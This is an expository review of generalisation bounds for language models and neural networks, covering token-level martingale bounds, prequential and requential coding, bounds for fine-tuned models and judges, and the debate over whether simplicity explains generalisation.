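Counting weights gives no useful bound, even with 20 training tokens per weight. At 32 bits per weight, the description length is 1.6 bits per token, which makes the penalty in the countable-hypothesis bound about three quarters of the full range of the loss. The bound also requires independent examples and a loss with a limited range, but tokens in a document depend on one another and log loss has no upper limit.

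### A bound for dependent tokens

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, only extremely compressed models had useful bounds. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that GPT-2 models compressed this heavily wrote ungrammatical text. They derived a bound that counts tokens instead.

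To limit the loss, they mix the model's prediction $p_\theta$ with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p_h=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a vocabulary of 32,000, no token has a probability below 1/320,000, so the loss cannot exceed 18.3 bits. The mixing adds at most 0.15 bits per token.

The dependence between tokens is easier to deal with than it looks. Fix a model in advance, and compare its loss on each token with the loss one would expect given the preceding text. Whatever came before, the expected difference is zero. The running total of these differences is a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality limits its drift much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. If each model again gets its own share of the failure probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model $h$ satisfies

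$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\ \le\ -\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $\Delta$ is the range of the loss in bits.

The left-hand side averages the loss over fresh draws of each next token but keeps the contexts from the sample, so it differs from the loss on new text. If every context completely determined the next token, the fresh draws would match the sample, and a model that had only memorised the text would do perfectly. Real text usually allows several continuations, which Lotfi and colleagues confirmed by sampling from the language model LLaMA2-7B. They also estimated the left-hand side for several sizes of GPT-2 and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks, though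 they compared only a few models from one family.

They then computed the bound for public versions of LLaMA2 with weights rounded to 2 bits each, using a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound on log loss (bits per token) | Bound on error of the top prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26 |
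| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99 |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in practical use. They get worse as the models grow, even though larger models have a lower training loss, because the penalty grows with the square root of the number of weights. With a loss range of 18 bits, the penalty would be about 1.1 bits for the smallest model and 3.6 bits for the largest, which has ten times as many weights.

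Lotfi and colleagues also asked whether such bounds certify anything beyond simple word statistics. On 9 billion tokens of web text, the bound for a small GPT-2 model was 7.6 bits. Among frequency tables, the one that predicts each token from the previous one had the best bound, 10.5 bits. Tables with longer contexts had worse bounds because they take so many bits to store. GPT-2 has therefore learned more than common pairs of tokens. However, a version limited to the previous four tokens has a bound of 7.9 bits, so very little of the guarantee depends on longer contexts.

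### Using the variation in the losses

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the bound by taking account of how much the losses actually vary, not just their largest possible range. Suppose a code describes model $h$ in $L(h)$ bits and there are $D$ training tokens. The complexity per token, in nats, is

$$C=\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(|K|/\delta)}{D},$$

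where $K$ is a finite list of values for a constant in the proof. The second term in the numerator is negligible for large models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a smoothed version of the model has an expected loss of at most

$$\hat R+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}.$$

The first term, $\hat R$, is the training loss. The term $C\ln V$ allows for rare but very large losses, and it shrinks faster than a square-root term as the data grow. $\Sigma$ measures how far the actual losses are from the average losses that the model's own probabilities imply. If the two match on every token, $\Sigma$ is close to zero. The last term is the penalty for smoothing the predictions.

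Finzi and colleagues evaluated this bound on the Pythia models, with about 20 training tokens per weight and the weights rounded to 4 bits, which makes $C$ about 0.14. The terms $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ then add about 1.5 and 0.5 nats to the training loss. For comparison, guessing tokens uniformly at random gives a loss of about 10.8 nats.

If bits per weight and tokens per weight stay fixed, $C$ doesn't change as models grow. The bound still improves with scale, because larger models have lower training losses that vary less, and rounding their weights does less damage. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't explain why a model's complexity is low.

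### Describing a model through its data

A file of rounded weights grows with the number of weights, even if the model has learned almost nothing. *Prequential coding* avoids this by describing the training data instead of the weights.

The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, and both sides then train their copies identically on that batch. They repeat this with the updated network for each later batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model. The message length is the sum of the log losses on the batches, each measured before the network trains on that batch. The marginal likelihood splits into successive predictions in the same way, but here ordinary training replaces Bayes's rule.

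If the batches $X_t$ come from a distribution $P^*$ and the network predicts them with $P_t$, the expected length is

$$\sum_tH(X_t)+\sum_t\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_t)\big].$$

The first sum is the entropy of the data, the bits that even a perfect predictor would need. The second is the extra bits needed because the predictions are imperfect. A billion fair coin tosses therefore take at least a billion bits, although there is nothing to learn except that the coin is fair. Two billion tokens of text with an average loss of 4 bits per token take 8 billion bits, while storing a network's 100 million weights at full 32-bit precision takes only 3.2 billion.

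A common shortcut subtracts the bits that the same data would take under the final model, which leaves the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Finzi and colleagues used this estimate to extrapolate how the generalisation gap shrinks with scale. But nobody could reconstruct the model from a message that short, so the estimate is not the length of an actual code and cannot support a proven bound.

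### Requential coding

The receiver doesn't need the real training data to end up with a good model, because other data from nearly the same distribution would do. Qiu and colleagues introduced requential coding, which relies on this. It involves a *student*, the model the receiver ends up with, and a *teacher*, typically a network of the same design that trains on real data.

1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and the same seed for generating random numbers.
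2. The student generates candidate batches of data. Because they share the seed, both sides can produce the same numbered list of candidates.
3. The sender accepts one candidate, using a rule that compares its probability under the teacher and the student. The rule ensures that the accepted batch is distributed like a random sample from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits only the candidate's number.
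5. Both sides train the student on that batch. The teacher trains on more real data, and the process repeats with the updated networks.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution at step $t$ and $P_t$ is the student's, the whole message takes approximately

$$L\approx\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose the student gives four words equal probability and the teacher gives all its probability to one of them. It takes four candidates on average to find a match, so sending the candidate's number takes about two bits, which is also the KL divergence. If the teacher also gives the four words equal probability, the sender can always accept the first candidate and has almost nothing to transmit. Naming a specific word would take two bits in either case. With coin tosses, the teacher's and student's probabilities soon agree, and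 further data add almost nothing to the message.

Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further in two ways. They average the teacher's recent weights, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also reset the teacher to the student's current state from time to time and train it on real data until it regains its earlier loss, which usually leaves it closer to the student than the old teacher was.

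### Larger models with shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on models with about 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. They used web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and images split into pixels. The requential code was shorter than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, and clearly shorter on characters and pixels. The prequential code was longer than 32 bits per weight. Requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding.

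Qiu and colleagues also measured how many bits each model needed to match the smallest model's final loss on each dataset. This number fell as the models grew, even though the number of weights rose about a hundredfold. Larger models learn more from each batch, so they reach the same loss in fewer steps and need fewer selections from the teacher. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code at equal loss. However, decoding a larger model or an ensemble takes more computation, and they think smaller models might also compress further if more computation went into compressing them.

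With these code lengths, the bound of Finzi and colleagues improved as models grew. For models trained on 2 billion characters, it fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the number of weights rose from 1.7 million to 247 million. Guessing uniformly among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats per character.

With compute-optimal training, the bound for the 247-million-weight model was only 0.26 nats above its training loss. According to the formula, a gap this small requires a code of less than half a bit per weight. A code of 4 bits per weight would add at least 1.16 nats, even if rounding the weights did not raise the loss.

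The number of bits per weight also fell as compute-optimal models grew, roughly following a power law among the five largest models tested on each dataset. If the trend continued indefinitely, $C$ would approach zero and the guaranteed gap would vanish, but this extrapolates from models with at most about a billion weights and is not proven for larger ones.

The bound also gets worse when training data are repeated. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the complexity penalty rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound started to rise. They interpret this as gradual memorisation. However, the code length cannot fall during training, even if the model forgets what it learned earlier, so with a fixed number of distinct tokens the penalty cannot fall either. A rising upper bound also does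 not prove that the true loss is rising.

### What the certificate covers

The requential code describes the student, not the teacher or a language model already in use. Training a student to imitate an existing model produces only an imperfect copy. Measuring the student's code length requires this training, whereas rounding the weights of a finished model does not. Training the teacher alongside the student takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

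Sending the model this way is also impractical. Qiu and colleagues report roughly one bit per weight for compute-optimal models, which works out to about 0.05 bits per token. A batch of 524,288 tokens then takes about 26,000 bits, so the sender would have to search through about $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead draw batches directly from the teacher, which trains the student on data with the same distribution, and add up the KL divergences. This is legitimate because the bound holds as long as a short code exists, even if no one can find it quickly. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that random variation in the message length is below 1% of the total with 99% probability.

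The theorem behind Qiu and colleagues' result, like the bound of Lotfi and colleagues, covers new tokens drawn after the training contexts. Qiu and colleagues describe the result as a bound on loss on real test data, but applying it to new documents requires a further assumption.

A bound can also be valid without identifying what caused a model to generalise, because the bound's prior may have played no part in training, as Wilson notes. A short code proves that the model is simple relative to its data, but not that training selected for simplicity.

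### Bounds for adapted models

Describing how a language model was adapted to a task can take far fewer bits than describing what it learned in its original training. The base model adds nothing to the description length if it does not depend on the task's examples. As with the image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, the resulting bound concerns only what the model learned after pretraining.

A short enough prompt can have a useful error bound even with very little data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model's probability for a prompt as the prior. On a hate-speech task with 160 examples, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2% and a reported bound of 46.8%. That calculation leaves out a factor of two in the last term, and the formula as printed gives about 61%. The simpler countable-hypothesis bound still gives a non-vacuous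 guarantee of about 38% for the same prompt. A longer prompt chosen for accuracy alone had a lower training error but a higher test error and a vacuous bound.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model samples its answers at random, so chance enters through the answers as well as through the choice of training problems. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) draw random numbers in advance, add them to the scores of the possible tokens, and always choose the token with the highest total, so that the answer depends only on the problem, the random numbers and the model. They first train a large adaptation, then distil it into a tiny one. For a 100-bit adaptation and 10,000 problems, the bound's penalty is about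 6 percentage points with many sampled answers per problem. In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the adapted model's measured accuracy.

Another approach limits how much information can reach the model during adaptation. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, try random changes to a model and record only which version does better on the whole dataset. After $b$ two-way comparisons there are at most $2^b$ possible results, however many weights change. With 10,000 examples, about 280 comparisons keep the gap between training and test accuracy within 10 percentage points with 95% probability. In their experiments, a few hundred evaluations improved mathematical reasoning in models with billions of weights.

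Language models also serve as judges of whether another model's responses are safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error of such judges after small adaptations. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the adaptation took 576 bits, of which 512 recorded a separate scaling factor for each layer. Sharing one factor across layers reduced the total to 80 bits. With 1,000 labelled examples, this would cut the countable-hypothesis penalty from about 46 to 18 percentage points. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the size of the adaptation affected the bounds more than the size of the base model did. The guarantee applies only while the judged model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same, so any change requires a new calculation.

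## Does a preference for simplicity explain generalisation, or assume it?

A short description of a model can certify that its error on new data will be close to its training error. Researchers disagree about whether this also explains why networks generalise. Wilson thinks it does, and that long-standing theory was enough to resolve the puzzle. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the explanation assumes that simple models suit the data, which is what most needs explaining.

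### The case that nothing needed rethinking

Wilson's central idea is the *soft inductive bias*, which keeps every model available but prefers some to others when they fit equally well. A hard restriction instead removes models from the class, as when a convolutional network has to apply the same filters across the whole image. The penalised polynomial and the Gaussian process both use soft biases, so Wilson concludes that models other than neural networks can also fit noise and still predict well.

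Soft biases can also do as well as hard restrictions. Wilson cites a 2021 method by Marc Finzi and others that turns restrictions on a network's design into preferences. A molecule's properties do not change when it rotates, and a preference for this symmetry worked as well as building it into the network. When the data were only approximately symmetric, the preference did much better.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* applies the idea to dataset size. It mixes the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with those of ViT-B/16, a large transformer, and penalises reliance on the transformer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

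| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Mixture | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The mixture matches the better network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but falls three points short on CIFAR-100.

Wilson relies on the countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds for formal support. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a good measure of generalisation must at least distinguish true labels from random ones, and these bounds do. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training, so extra weights can strengthen the preference for simple models. He suggests that flat solutions fill a larger share of the volume in larger networks, but calls the full reason an open question.

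The bounds are weaker evidence than Wilson suggests. He cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 to show how tight they can be, but that bound's data-dependent prior makes it little more than a test on held-out images.

The bounds also do little to explain why fitting noise is so harmless. Suppose annotators give 10% of 50,000 images a random wrong label from the other nine classes. Nothing in the images predicts these mistakes, so recording them takes about 0.79 bits per image, or 39,000 bits in all. A model that fits every label contains this information, so its description must on average be at least that long. Even the sharper bound for zero training error then allows an error of about 42%, although the model's true error might be barely above 10%.

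### The case that something is missing

Sterkenburg and colleagues start from the classical proofs that a learner is guaranteed a small generalisation gap if its model class is simple, or if it accepts a somewhat worse fit to use a simpler class. Neither guarantee assumes that simple models are more likely to be true.

The guarantees do not require individual models to be simple. Suppose we pick 1,000 classifiers at random, before seeing any data, from all the ways of labelling every possible image. Almost certainly, none has a short program. But with 50,000 training images, there is a 95% probability that none of the 1,000 has a true error more than about one percentage point above its training error. Conversely, the curves $\sin\alpha x$ have only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but the classifiers they define have infinite VC dimension. Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the simplicity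 of individual models is "only incidental" to such arguments.

Recent explanations rely instead on properties of a single model, such as small weights, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any of these properties to generalisation in the way the classical theorems do for classes of models. They think calling such properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

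Compression bounds seem to be a counterexample, because they apply to an individual model. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds depend on a prior and are tight only if models that the prior favours happen to fit the data, so the assumption about the data remains.

### One model in two codes

We can test this reply with an example. In an ordinary programming language, classifier $f$ might have a 10,000-bit program, while classifier $g$, which relies on a long list of random numbers, takes 200,000 bits. We can then change the language so that the single bit 0 stands for $g$ and every other program starts with an extra 1. The table shows the penalty that the countable-hypothesis bound adds to the training error, for 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence.

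| Classifier | Length in ordinary code | Penalty | Length in altered code | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 10,000 bits | 26 points | 10,001 bits | 26 points |
| $g$ | 200,000 bits | over 100 points | 1 bit | 0.6 points |

The bound is valid in either code, as long as we choose the code before seeing the training data. If we choose the altered code and $g$ then fits all 50,000 labels, its true error is at most 0.6%. This is reasonable, because a classifier chosen in advance would have only about one chance in $10^{218}$ of fitting them all if its true error were 1%. In the ordinary code, a perfect fit by $g$ gives no guarantee about its true error, because there are enough programs of $g$'s length to fit any labels.

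The short codeword does not make $g$ accurate. On real photographs it would probably get about 90% of the training labels wrong, and the upper bound on its true error would be about 91%.

The bound works because only a limited number of models can have short codewords. At most $2^{10{,}000}$ models have a codeword of exactly 10,000 bits, so these models form a limited class that classical theory covers. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that Wilson's theorem is essentially a case of *structural risk minimisation*, a classical method that penalises a model according to the complexity of its class. The theorem therefore applies to individual models, but its bound depends on the length of a model's codeword in a code fixed in advance, not on any simplicity in the model itself.

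Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and Wilson answers this with the *invariance theorem*. A program in one language also works in another if we add a compiler, so the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of the shortest compiler. Wilson estimates this length at kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data.

That is a good answer for large language models but not for CIFAR-10, where the training labels total only about 21 kilobytes. One extra kilobyte raises the penalty for a 10,000-bit model from 26 to 35 percentage points. Unusual languages can also need much longer compilers. A compiler from the altered code to the ordinary one must contain $g$, which takes 200,000 bits.

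Musat likewise notes that, on finite data, one can choose a language to suit any notion of simplicity. He mentions a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and others to favour programs that are short when they can use all information that already existed. This would narrow the choice of language, but would not show that models with short descriptions in that language fit photographs.

### A theorem and an observation

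The dispute is easier to settle if we separate two claims. The first is that a model that fits the data will generalise if it has a short enough description in a code fixed in advance. This has been proved for independent examples. The second is that models with short descriptions do fit real data, and we can establish this only by observation.

Classical theory also depends on facts about the data. A small class guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but every model in the class may predict badly, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Still, with a small class we know before training that the gap will be small. With a large network, we find out how short the model's description is only after training, and on random labels it would be long, so even the small gap depends on the data.

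The experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* support the empirical claim. The file compressor bzip2 reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but to 837 megabytes when the data was randomly shuffled first. It reduced speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes, or 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Much of the saving on the reviews therefore came from structure in the data rather than inefficient storage. But structured inputs can still have unpredictable labels, as in the random-label experiment, which paired ordinary photographs with random labels.

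The evidence from labels is more relevant. A trained classifier can shorten the list of labels, as in the earlier example of a sender and receiver. The paper adds up the bits for the shortened list, the compressed network and the decoding program (about 2.5 kilobytes). The total was well below the length of the plain list for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets tested. The test counts the model's own length and uses no test data, and almost no random labelling would pass it, so it is not circular.

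In another experiment, researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. The images had no meaningful spatial structure, yet the network predicted well and its compression bounds were close to its test errors. A preference for short descriptions can therefore be useful outside the field the network was designed for.

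Training can also strengthen the preference for simplicity. Sequences from untrained GPT-2 models had an average estimated complexity of about 98.0 bits, compared with 98.4 for uniformly random ones. After training, the averages fell to between 46 and 61 bits. Most of this preference therefore came from the training text, so a language model's bias partly reflects regularities in its data. The paper acknowledges that its results may not hold for all datasets, because no mathematical proof can establish which datasets occur in the world.

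### Is the world simple?

If simple models do suit real data, physics may help explain why. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, note that there are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible greyscale images with a million pixels. An arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate probability for each image. They argue that neural networks need far fewer parameters because physical processes tend to have regularities such as symmetry and locality.

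These regularities can greatly reduce the number of coefficients needed to describe a distribution over images. In a simplified example, the logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of terms, including one for each pair of pixels. A million pixels form about 500 billion pairs, each with its own coefficient. If only neighbouring pixels affect each other directly, about two million pairs remain. If the effect is also the same everywhere in the image, the pair terms need only two coefficients, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones.

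Networks can calculate such sums with few hidden units. Lin and colleagues prove that four hidden units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so a network can build any polynomial from groups of these units. A classifier can calculate one polynomial for each class, such as "cat" or "dog", and a standard output layer then applies Bayes's rule to turn the results into probabilities.

Lin and colleagues say that their argument concerns what networks can represent and how large they must be to do so, not whether training finds the right weights. Simple laws can also produce data that are very hard to predict. An encryption program, for example, is short, but its output looks random to anyone without the key.

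Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a general claim that the world is simple rests on strong metaphysical assumptions. They also warn against inferring this claim from the success of machine learning, since the claim is supposed to explain that success. The warning applies less to Lin and colleagues, because physicists found evidence for locality and symmetry without using neural networks. But the symmetries of physics don't establish that a short rule can tell cats from dogs.

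### Do people make their data simple?

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider whether simple patterns come partly from how people produce datasets, by deciding on the categories, collecting examples and putting them in a standard form. Even when nobody inserts the patterns by hand, as with an image classifier that receives only pixel values, the choice of what to collect may be enough to produce them.

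CIFAR-10 fits this account because its creators kept only images with clear labels. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) likewise observes that people encounter few images halfway between a cat and a dog. If most examples lie far from the boundary between classes, a classifier does not need to draw it very precisely.

Curation probably explains less about language models, whose developers collect huge amounts of existing text with much less selection. Sterkenburg and colleagues present the idea as a direction for research and do not measure the effect of curation. Researchers could test it by comparing how well labels compress before and after a dataset's creators remove unclear examples.

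### Does the match hold only in some domains?

Simplicity may also suit some kinds of data and not others. Batterman and Woodward propose a specific reason why it suits images. They cite photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s. The variation in brightness at spatial frequency $k$ (how rapidly brightness changes across the image) followed

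$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}},$$

where $A$ depends on the overall contrast and $\eta$ is a small correction. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to roughly a quarter, at every scale. Brightness changes little within an object and jumps at its edges.

Batterman and Woodward argue that a preference for smooth functions with small norms works because images have this structure, and may fail on data without it. Their argument omits a further requirement, that similar photographs have similar labels. This is needed because a classifier's smoothness is about how its answer changes from one photograph to another, while smoothness within a photograph is about how brightness varies from pixel to pixel.

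In other kinds of data, similar inputs do not always have similar labels. In a table of electricity prices, for example, the label may change abruptly from one day of the week to the next. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks do better on such data with a weaker preference for smooth functions.

They replaced the ReLU with a piecewise-linear curve that had about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve predictions on held-out examples. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output varied along straight lines between training examples.

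For image classification, the learned curves barely improved on ReLUs, and some closely resembled a smooth variant that is already popular. But on 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, while networks with learned curves did about as well as the trees. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and on some the smoother ReLU networks did quite well.

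Teney and colleagues also kept the images the same but had the network predict each class's number, such as 7 for "horse", instead of choosing a class. ReLU networks did worse on this version, and more complex functions gave higher accuracy. Whether a simple function suits a task can therefore depend on how people encode the answers, much as a description's length depends on the code.

The difference was even larger on arithmetic tasks. Across 22 such tasks, a single curve learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. On addition modulo 27, a learned curve made training about ten times faster.

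These results are evidence against a universal preference for smoothness, but much weaker evidence against a preference for short descriptions. Addition modulo 27 takes one line of code, although its output jumps from 26 to 0. A decision tree can also have a short description and sharp boundaries. The results are also compatible with the compression bounds for tabular data, because a network can have a useful guarantee even if a decision tree predicts better. They support Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint that "simplicity" refers to quite different properties.

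Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias towards simplicity works well on average. Where it does not, one can choose a learner by testing candidates on held-out data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* calculates that if one used 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million trained models, the gap between held-out and true error would be below 3.4 percentage points with over 99% probability. This guarantee does not require the world to be simple, but it is useful only if at least one candidate predicts well.
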